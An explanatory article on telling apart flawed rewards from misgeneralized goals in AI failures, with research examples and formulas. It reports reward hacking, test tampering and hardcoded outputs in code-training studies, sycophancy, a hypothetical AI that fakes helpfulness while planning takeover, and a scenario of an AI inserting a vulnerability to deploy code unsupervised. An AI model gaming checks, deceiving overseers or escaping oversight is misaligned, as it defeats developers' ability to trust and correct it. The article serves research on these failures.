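# AI failures caused by both a flawed reward and a misgeneralized goal: what to conclude when diagnostic tests disagree

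## What does it mean to blame a failure on the reward or on the learned goal?

In reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward, a number that rates each of an AI system's actions or answers, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores higher. When a system trained this way misbehaves, researchers usually blame either a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour or a system that learned the wrong goal even though the reward was right. The distinction matters because the two diagnoses suggest different repairs, but a single failure can have both causes.

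### From rewards to a policy

In each round of training, the system encounters a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters so that actions that brought more reward become more likely in similar situations. After many rounds, this produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

Language models can go through the same loop, with a question as the situation and a written answer as the action. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice maths problems with two rewards, one for using the required format and one for picking the correct option. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, so a model that reasoned badly could still get full reward if it used the format and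 picked the correct option.

The reward affects the policy only during training, after which the policy does what training made likely. Rewards also cover only the situations that came up in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this limit with two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Since both score well, which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some patterns over others) and on luck, such as the random numbers from which the parameters started.

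A policy can miss the intended objective, meaning what the designers wanted, because the scores were wrong or because they fit more than one goal and the policy learned the wrong one.

### A flawed reward: CoastRunners

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, human players understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score would mean good racing. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

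The agent had correctly learned what the reward favored. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues attribute the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Here the small rewards changed the best policy to one that went in circles. A stronger learning algorithm would not have helped, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good one may find loopholes that a weaker one misses.

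A flawed reward is a training reward that scores some unwanted behaviour at least as high as the wanted behaviour. This flaw is also called reward misspecification or outer misalignment, and exploiting it is called "specification gaming" or "reward hacking". Flawed rewards also occur outside badly designed games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but did not make its answers more accurate.

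Strange behaviour under a strange reward is not enough to show that the reward is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom tool for reinforcement learning in which students can edit the rewards. With a reward of +20 for falling into a pit, seeking the pit is the best policy, so the reward is at fault. With a reward of +5, the agent also seeks the pit, but only because it has not learned enough to do better. The two cases look the same to someone watching the agent, but comparing the learned policy with the best policy under the written reward tells them apart. The tool's developers at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

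### A misgeneralized goal: CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and everything else is worth nothing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many different levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

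This reward was not flawed, since agents received it for collecting the coin and for nothing else, both before and after the coin was moved. But "get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned identical rewards on every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn. A distribution shift, in which a system meets situations that differ from those in training, revealed the difference between the two goals. Putting the coin in a random place on 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour without any change to the reward.

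Goal misgeneralization, also called inner misalignment, occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. A failure without competent behavior doesn't count. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent had generalized badly, but it had no discernible goal.

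Mishra and colleagues built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. In their biased training set, the correct answer was always option A, so every reward was factually right, but "always choose A" earned as much as solving the problem. When they then shuffled the options, Llama 3.1-8B trained this way chose A 94 percent of the time and got 31 percent of the problems right, where chance would be 25 percent. The same model trained on the same problems with the correct answer shuffled among the four options chose A 26 percent of the time and got 82 percent right. The larger Qwen2.5 models, trained on the biased set with the same reward, mostly went on solving the problems. A correct reward therefore did not by itself determine whether the shortcut took hold, which also depended on the model.

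Even these cases are open to argument, because Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. By that definition, a coin that never moves during training is a specification mistake, and the CoinRun failure seems to be the designers' fault too. The two kinds of failure are distinct only if "reward" means the scores themselves and not the choice of situations in which the system earned them. Langosco and colleagues use the word in this narrower sense, as do most later papers.

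### Ngo's rule and what it leaves out

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo turned the distinction into a test that needs no view inside the system. The procedure in *Outer vs inner misalignment* is to train a policy until it gets high reward, put it in a different environment without retraining, and see which of four things happens:

- The policy behaves incompetently. This is a failure of capability.
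- It behaves competently and desirably. This is what everyone hoped for.
- It behaves competently and undesirably, and the original reward function gives it a high score. The reward is at fault.
- It behaves competently and undesirably, and the original reward function gives it a low score. The goal has misgeneralized.

The rule handles the standard cases well. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon scores high under the game's points, so the failure is in the reward. In CoinRun, the failure is in the learned goal, because running past a coin scores zero under a reward for coins. Langosco and colleagues draw the same contrast in a footnote, between unintended behaviour that scores highly and behaviour that scores poorly on the training reward.

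Langosco and colleagues offer a way to make "competently", the vaguest word in the rule, more precise. Let τ be the path that the policy follows in the test environment. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path for an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability for a device that follows a fixed rule, averaged over possible rules. Goal misgeneralization requires a low test reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the calculation gave a policy heading for the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and a policy that had memorized one route and got lost a probability of about 0.07. In large environments the sums quickly become intractable, so in practice people judge competence by eye.

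A deeper limitation is that the rule can never attribute a failure to both the reward and the learned goal, whatever the system's history, because any given behaviour scores either high or low. Ngo added the condition "undesirable" specifically to make alignment, reward failure and goal failure disjoint categories.

In a hypothetical extension of the CoastRunners example, someone puts the trained boat on a course whose lagoon contains no targets, and the boat still circles in the lagoon, collecting nothing. This behaviour scores low on the original reward, so under the rule it counts as a goal failure. That is partly right, because the boat is repeating a habit that no longer earns reward, but it acquired the habit only because a flawed reward had reinforced it. If the same boat were put back on the old course with its parameters unchanged, its circling would count as a reward failure. The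 rule therefore classifies behaviour in a particular environment without tracing where the behaviour came from.

Ngo recognized a related difficulty in applying the rule, which requires evaluating the original reward in the new environment. This is easy enough when the environments are similar. When they are very different, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward, and the distinction becomes less clear. Ngo therefore asked what caused the behavior instead of how the reward would score it, while conceding that rewards and inductive biases both contribute to every action a policy takes.

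### The pull-request quiz

In 2022 Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, tested the distinction on people who use it. He gave a quiz to more than ten full-time researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The quiz had two scenarios about a system that writes pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to software that takes effect when someone with the authority to merge it does so.

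In the plain scenario, people describe the feature they want in conversation, and the AI writes the code and submits it as a pull request. Human programmers review the pull request, and if it is useful, they merge it and the AI receives a reward. The programmers judge every pull request correctly during training. After deployment, the AI builds human farms, where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

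In the deception scenario, the training and the correct judgements are the same, but the AI noticed during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to make the humans think it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the plain scenario outer misalignment, a fault in the reward. Almost all called the deception scenario inner misalignment, a fault in the learned goal.

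Those answers are inconsistent. The deception scenario is the plain scenario with more information. If the extra details make it clearly a goal failure, then someone who lacks them should call the plain scenario either a goal failure or ambiguous, and calling it a reward failure is hard to defend.

A respondent could consistently answer "probably the reward" before hearing the deception story and "the goal" after, if they thought the story very unlikely given only the plain facts. At least one reader later defended roughly this position. Shah doubted that it explained the result, since most researchers would find the deception story fairly likely on the plain facts, and the people in the survey changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. Shah's guess is that people think "outer" when they hear a description of a training process and "inner" when they hear a description of what goes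 on inside the model. If so, the labels depended on how the scenario was described. Most serious failures involve both a training process that produces a bad model and a bad model that then does something, so they can usually be described either way.

This survey is too small and informal for its proportions to be reliable, but the logical point does not depend on them.

### Rewards that nobody gave

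A careful definition might have helped the respondents, and the obvious one compares objectives. Shah and colleagues distinguish three: the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind; the design objective, which they use to build the system; and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. A reward failure is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and a goal failure is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

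In the farms example, if the design objective was "how well the pull request implements the feature, in a programmer's judgement", useless print statements score badly, so the AI has departed from the design and the goal is to blame. If the objective was "whether a programmer merges the pull request", the farms score very well and the reward is to blame. The two descriptions agreed throughout training because the programmers merged the useful pull requests and only those. Nobody had to decide what reward a coerced merge would earn. Shah argues that the verdict depends entirely on that missing decision, so one can know everything that happened and still not know which category applies.

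CoinRun avoids the problem because its reward is a short piece of code, which anyone can run on a level with the coin moved to see what reward it gives. A reward that consists of human judgements can't be checked this way for situations the humans never saw.

Asking them, or querying the trained reward model that often stands in for them, helps less than it seems to, because a reward that nobody gave during training had no influence on the policy. It is therefore odd to use that reward to decide what caused the policy's behaviour. Readers of the quiz raised this objection, and Shah agreed.

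Another approach is to look only at the feedback the system actually received and ask whether any of it was bad. This avoids having to imagine rewards for human farms, but it requires a definition of bad feedback. If bad feedback means rewarding bad outputs, both scenarios are goal failures. If it also includes rewarding good outputs produced for bad reasons, the deception scenario becomes a reward failure, and the plain one is ambiguous because it leaves out the AI's reasons. Shah concluded that people should stop classifying arbitrary failures as reward or goal failures, a proposal that is still disputed.

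Shah and colleagues ran into this problem with a real model, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization, because if training contained few harmful questions, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted the rewards as well as the intended objective did. But the human labellers had been told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, and then the reward would be at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some labellers had preferred such answers and others had not. Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right.

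### When both are true

A split among labellers could also mean that the reward was somewhat wrong and the model generalized badly from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalize undesirably. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the two kinds of failure often interact and amplify each other. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that its own two categories, incorrect inputs to training and flawed cognition in the model, may not be clearly separable.

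That last work also contains a pull-request story, but unlike in Shah's quiz, the reward depends on how many of the AI's pull requests get deployed. Reviewers let through some with subtle defects, so the reward is flawed from the start. The AI learns the goal of getting pull requests deployed. After the developers give it more permissions and less oversight, it pursues that goal in new ways, such as slipping in a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code unsupervised. The flawed reward encouraged the goal, and the added permissions and reduced oversight let the AI do more damage in pursuing it than it did in training, so it seems unpromising to ask which of the two was really responsible.

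Engineers have three main kinds of test for finding out what caused a failure. In a retraining test, they correct the reward, retrain with everything else unchanged, and check whether the failure disappears. In a shift test, they keep the trained policy fixed and place it in situations where pursuing the suspected goal no longer produces the rewarded behaviour, as when the coin was moved in CoinRun. In an internal-evidence test, they look for the suspected goal inside the system, for instance in the values that the CoinRun network assigned to scenes with and without a coin, or in a language model's written reasoning.

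These tests tend to agree when a failure has only one of the two causes, but they can disagree when it has both, as the made-up boat shows. If an engineer retrains the boat with a reward for finishing the race and it stops circling, she would conclude that the original reward was to blame. If she instead takes the original boat and removes the targets from the lagoon, and it still circles for no points, she would conclude that the learned goal was to blame. Both tests are carried out correctly, so an engineer who runs only one will be confident in her answer but miss the other cause.

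## How can one failure have both causes?

The reward is one of the inputs to the training that produces the learned goal. Finding a fault in either the reward or the goal therefore does not rule out a fault in the other.

### Four inputs and one output

Four factors determine the policy that training produces: the reward, the situations in which the system earns it, the system's disposition before training, and the learning algorithm, including settings such as how far to adjust the parameters after each reward. The learned goal is part of the resulting policy, so it is not a fifth factor.

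A reward and a learned goal can both cause the same failure because the reward helps to shape the goal, and the goal leads to the failure. Similarly, smoking helps to block arteries, and a blocked artery brings on a heart attack. It makes more sense to ask whether smoking or inherited high cholesterol did more to block the artery than to ask whether smoking or the blockage caused the attack. Likewise, it makes more sense to compare the reward with the other inputs that shape the goal, which are the training situations, the prior disposition and the algorithm, than with the goal itself.

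A diagnosis of goal misgeneralization therefore rules out the reward as the cause, but doesn't identify which of the other inputs was responsible. In CoinRun, the training situations are the likely cause, because the coin never moved. In the multiple-choice experiment where the answer was always A, the same training affected some models far more than others, so their prior dispositions mattered too.

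Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, work from nearly the same list, varying the starting model, the prompts and the reward but not the algorithm. Some of their runs used random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are good, so any consistent change must come from another input. With random rewards on 100 maths prompts, a version of the language model OLMo 3 fell from 86 to about 32 percent on a test of school maths, but lost only two or three points on general knowledge and on following instructions. With random rewards on 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores collapsed on all three. Since the rewards were uninformative in both cases, the choice of prompts determined how far the damage spread.

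The same method isolates the prior disposition. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two saved stages of one model, OLMo-2, responded differently to training on identical answers with identical random rewards. In a better-known case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths benchmark from random rewards, against 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations, including that Qwen had already seen the test problems. The cause is still unsettled, but all three explanations involve something the model had before this training. The algorithm can also be isolated, and *SimHack* (2026) reports that one starting model can follow very different paths into reward hacking under different training recipes.

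### The formula for reward training with a penalty

A simple formula shows how two of these inputs, the reward and the prior disposition, combine. When developers train a language model on a reward, they often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. This keeps its language fluent and limits reward hacking. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximize as

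average of r(x,y) − β · D(π‖π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x,y) is the reward for that answer. π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

The policy that maximizes this is

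π∗(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any one prompt, some rearranging turns the quantity to maximize into β · log Z(x) − β · D(π‖π∗). The first term does not depend on π at all, and the second can never rise above zero, which it reaches only when π equals π∗. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its form to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory.

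Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward, which Bhalla and colleagues call an "exponential tilt". The formula includes all four inputs: the reward r, the prior disposition π₀, the training situations (the prompts x), and β, which belongs to the algorithm. It also assumes that the algorithm reaches the optimum.

Now suppose that a prompt has just one bad answer and one good one. Dividing the formula for the bad answer by the formula for the good one removes Z(x), and taking logarithms leaves

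log-odds of the bad answer after training = log-odds before training + (r(bad) − r(good))/β

The odds are the chance of the bad answer divided by the chance of the good one, so a 20 percent chance of the bad answer means odds of 1 to 4. The failure rate depends on the sum of two terms, one from the prior disposition and one from the reward gap.

### Two faults and four failure rates

Suppose the starting model gives the bad answer either 1 percent or 20 percent of the time, and the reward gap divided by β is either 0 or 3. A gap of 3 multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e³, or about 20. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 20 to 99, and odds of 1 to 4 become about 5 to 1.

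| Prior chance of the bad answer | Reward gap/β = 0 | Reward gap/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% (neither fault) | 17% (reward only) |
| 20% | 20% (disposition only) | 83% (both) |

Repairing the reward lowers the failure rate from 83 percent to 20 percent, which removes 76 percent of the failures. Repairing the disposition instead lowers it to 17 percent, which removes 80 percent. Both faults therefore pass the but-for test for most of the failures. The two reductions add up to 156 percent because many failures needed both faults and are counted under both repairs. The reductions can't be used as shares of the blame without a further rule for dividing it.

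Whether the two faults interact depends on the scale. In log-odds, their effects add, with the bad disposition contributing 3.2 and the flawed reward 3. In percentage points, the disposition alone adds 19 to the baseline and the reward alone adds 16, but together they add 82, far more than the sum of 35. People affected by the failures will usually care about the percentages.

The column for a gap of 0 best fits a case like CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the good and bad goals earned the same throughout training. A reward that scores a visibly bad answer as high as a good one is already flawed. A reward that marked the bad answer down would do better, and with a gap of −3 the 20 percent prior falls to about 1 percent. So the credit a reward repair gets depends partly on which new reward the engineer picks.

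*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same formula to sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. If p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, the change produced by training contains the factor p(1 − p), multiplied by a term for how much more agreement is rewarded than correction. When the starting model is nearly certain to correct the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and a reward that favours agreement does little harm. Likewise, in the table, the same reward flaw adds 16 points to a prior of 1 percent and 63 points to a prior of 20 percent.

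Shapira and colleagues also checked how common the reward flaw is. For each of many prompts containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the formula predicts, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and fell on the others. This test selects among finished answers instead of retraining the model, so it supports the formula's logic more than its exact numbers.

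### Where real training departs from the formula

According to the formula, a large enough reward gap can lift any answer whose starting probability is above zero. But a model has to produce an answer before it can earn a reward for it. Clay and colleagues trained several models to write a particular film quotation and rewarded only answers that contained it in full. A model that started at 0.31 percent ended at 0.71 percent, one that started at 0.48 percent reached 10 percent, and one that started at 3.5 percent reached 99.9 percent. With the same reward gap and β, the formula would give all three the same increase in log-odds, but the actual increases were about 0.8, 3.1 and 10.2. The models differed in other ways too, but the obvious explanation is that those with lower starting rates rarely produced the quotation and so had little to learn from.

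A small prior disposition therefore gives more protection than the table suggests, but only against some rewards. On a competition maths problem that the starting model solved 4 percent of the time, a reward for the correct final answer raised the success rate to 10 percent. A reward that also gave credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92 percent. Presumably the same goes for bad behaviour, so a flawed reward that gives credit for half-finished cheating would be more dangerous than one that gives credit only for a complete exploit.

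The formula also handles each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested how much this matters with a network small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. The network learned 64 single-digit multiplications from a faulty checker that accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer to each. Because both answers earned the same reward, the formula predicts that the ratio of their probabilities will not change.

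At the start of training, wrong answers made up about 13 percent of accepted answers. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for every problem, training cut this share to 2.5 percent. Each wrong answer lost reward on the 63 problems where the checker rejected it, and because the problems shared parameters, this also made the answer less likely on the one problem where it was accepted. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, that answer was never penalized. The share ended at 16 percent on average, with wide variation between runs, and a larger learning step raised it by about 60 percentage points. When each problem had separate parameters, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer.

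So a reward error on one prompt can do more or less harm depending on the rewards for other prompts, and even the direction of the effect can depend on the size of the learning step. The table helps explain why two faults can both matter, but it would be a poor way to forecast an actual model's failure rate.

### Four patterns

The relationship between the two faults changes a lot with the numbers used in the formula. The top two rows below use a reward gap of 7 times β, and the bottom row repeats the earlier example.

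| Pattern | Neither fault | Disposition only | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.001% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| Either enough | 1% | 90% | 92% | over 99% |
| Each adds to the other | 1% | 20% | 17% | 83% |

In some cases, neither fault does much alone, but together they produce the failure almost every time. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with real models. The task was to combine given numbers in a calculation that reaches a target. The model could edit both the file with its solution and the file with the test. The main reward was for passing the test, so rewriting the test earned that reward just as solving the puzzle did. Yet six of the eight models trained on this flawed reward got better at the puzzle without learning to cheat.

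The researchers then trained the models that had not cheated to imitate about 15,600 worked examples before the same reward training. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the examples and had cheated in about 1.2 percent of them without being asked to. The models still hardly ever cheated after this imitation stage, but reward training then raised Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate to over 96 percent. Removing the cheating examples kept its rate near zero, and leaving them in but reducing the reward when the model cheated held it below 20 percent. An engineer who tried only one of these repairs would have seen it work and might well have concluded that she had found the cause.

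The pattern did not hold for every model. Llama 3.1-8B stayed honest even after imitating the cheating examples, while Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat from the reward alone. Whether both causes are needed therefore depends on the model as well as the reward. A model's prior disposition also seems to have affected how it cheated. Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test, as in the examples, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, changed the target number to one it could reach.

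**Either cause may be enough by itself, which is called overdetermination.** Suppose a chatbot's starting model flatters users 90 percent of the time, and its raters strongly prefer flattery. If the developers correct the ratings to favour neither kind of answer, the retrained chatbot still flatters 90 percent of the time. If they keep the ratings but switch to a starting model that rarely flatters, training brings the rate back up to 92 percent. Someone who tried each repair separately would see little difference and might wrongly rule out both causes. Doing both brings the rate down to 1 percent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the corresponding point about dangerous goals in general, which can result from either misspecification or misgeneralization alone.

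**Each fault adds to the other.** Each causes a noticeable number of failures on its own, and the two together cause more. Sycophancy could easily work like this, when a model that already gives in to some users is trained on a reward that favours agreement. Fixing only one fault helps a lot but still leaves a problem that users would notice.

In a **chain**, the flawed reward creates a disposition that outlives it. The formula covers this if training has two rounds, because the policy from the first round is the starting model for the second. Suppose a flawed reward raises the rate of the bad answer from 1 to 17 percent, and the developers then replace it with a reward that scores both answers equally. After the second round the rate is still 17 percent, because the new reward does nothing to discourage the bad answer. Examples include the boat that keeps circling in an empty lagoon and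 the deployed language models that developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

Khalifa and colleagues found signs of a chain when they gave their trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. Before the imitation and reward training, 4 percent of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Afterwards, 41 percent were. On the puzzles, models had mostly tampered with the test, but here they wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests straight into their code. This suggests a general disposition to game tests instead of one memorized trick. Another language model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human annotators ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are less certain than the increase.

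When training has several stages, the same disposition can also be called either learned or prior, because what a model learns in one stage it carries into the next. An engineer who studies only the last stage will blame the starting model, while one who studies the whole history will blame a reward that the developers may have long since dropped.

### When the reward is itself a learned model

For many tasks nobody can write down the reward, so developers show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. In the usual method, the predicted chance that someone prefers B to A is exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the reward model's score, and training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded preferences. Developers then train the policy on these scores.

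In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how learning a reward from preferences goes wrong in three simulated robot tasks. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could compare a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
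|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two are equal in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling below zero once the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the patient's head. The policy moved the spoon there, and its behaviour scored more than twice as high under the learned reward as that of the policy that fed the patient properly. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, which means that a learned reward does well on test data but leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimizes it.

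For the policy, this is a case of a flawed reward, because the policy did what scored well. But the preferences were right, and the reward model generalized badly from them, much as the CoinRun agents generalized badly from a correct reward for coins. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) draws the same parallel with CoinRun. Tien and colleagues distinguish the two problems because goal misgeneralization assumes the true reward is present throughout training, and their policies never received it. That distinction is fair when applied to the policy alone. But the whole system, including the reward model, received correct feedback from people and still ended up with the wrong goal.

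The distribution shift also happened at an unusual time. The CoinRun agents met unfamiliar levels only after training, but the feeding robot's policy caused the shift during training, when its search for reward led the robot into situations that the reward model had never seen.

Other flaws in a learned reward come from the preferences it was trained on. If raters really do prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that favours agreement has learned those preferences correctly. Telling the two kinds of flaw apart requires looking at the preference data as well as the reward model's scores.

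A reward model is usually built from a language model, so it has a prior disposition too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences. Both scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". When Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings, the difference in values was widest at the start and narrowed with training. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama, and that amount did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen.

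The four inputs therefore shape first the reward model and then the policy. If a developer swaps a Llama-based reward model for a Gemma-based one and the failure disappears, the reward was certainly involved. But both reward models were trained on the same labels, and they differed in a disposition that each had before seeing any of them.

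## What does each test measure, and when will the tests disagree?

The three tests measure different things because they intervene at different points. Retraining changes the reward and produces a new policy. A shift test keeps the old policy and changes its environment. An internal-evidence test examines the old policy's internals or its written reasoning.

### Retraining with a corrected reward

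When an engineer retrains the same starting model and corrects only the reward, the change in the failure rate is the reward's effect for that model and those training situations. The effect could be quite different for another model. In the worked example from the formula, the flawed reward did far more harm to the model with the worse disposition.

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo suggested a graded version that measures how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few training examples would have been enough, the reward is clearly at fault. If the model leans so strongly towards the misbehaviour that rewards to prevent it are very hard to find, the inductive biases are at fault. Ngo thought that techniques for tracing a model's outputs to particular training examples might measure this and avoid a lot of retraining.

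A single retraining run can mislead because training is partly random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and observed them for more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed, the number that fixes training's random choices, could change the preference.

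Suppose a failure appears in 70 percent of training runs, whatever the reward is. An engineer who corrects the reward and retrains once has a 30 percent chance of seeing no failure and wrongly crediting the correction. If she retrains five times, the chance of seeing no failure in any run is about 0.2 percent. Some failures vary less between runs, and Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds. But nobody knows in advance which kind of failure they have, and five full training runs of a large language model are expensive.

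Correcting the reward can also change the training situations by accident. The reward for the coin is already right on the original CoinRun levels, but an engineer might still add a penalty for running past the coin. The penalty would never apply until she also added levels with the coin somewhere else. If the retrained agent then went for the coin, the new levels might have caused the whole improvement, since Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement from such levels without changing the reward.

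Even an engineer who leaves the levels unchanged can't hold the data completely fixed, because in reinforcement learning the policy helps determine which situations the agent meets. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns +1 for each apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes even after they had destroyed all the monsters and shields had become useless. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had the same reward but also met stretches without monsters, and they generalized correctly. A new reward that made the short-episode agents destroy monsters faster could presumably also have fixed the problem, by giving them practice in a world without monsters. The engineer using the retraining test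 would then attribute the improvement to the reward itself, though it came from the added experience.

An incomplete correction makes the reward look less important than it was. In the worked example with both faults, halving the reward gap lowers the failure rate only from 83 to 53 percent, while removing it would lower the rate to 20 percent. An engineer who thinks she has fixed the reward after halving the gap will attribute all the remaining failures to the model's disposition. Overcorrecting has the opposite effect, because a reward that penalizes the bad answer can eliminate a failure that came entirely from the starting model.

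Finally, the result depends on where the retraining starts. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 went on to a second stage with its own goal object. The researchers then had every agent choose between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes per pair. The features that agents had learned to seek in the first stage still influenced their choices after the second, even when the second goal had none of those features. A feature that appeared in both stages became more attractive and made new features harder to learn. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly.

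These are toy agents, but the result bears on the common shortcut of training the failed policy on the corrected reward instead of retraining from the starting model. If the failure persists after that, the new reward did not undo the habit, but the old reward may still have created it.

### Moving the trained policy to new situations

A shift test places the finished policy in situations where the suspected goal and the rewarded behaviour call for different actions, and shows which goal better fits what the policy does.

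*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the standard example. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent missed the coin in about 41 percent of the test levels. The coin often lies on the way to the right, so reaching it in the other levels is weak evidence that the agent was aiming for it. A crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right missed the coin in 44.5 percent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come just from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

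Langosco and colleagues scored their agents differently, so the rates in the two papers are not comparable. Their baseline was how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. A miss rate means little without some baseline for how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it.

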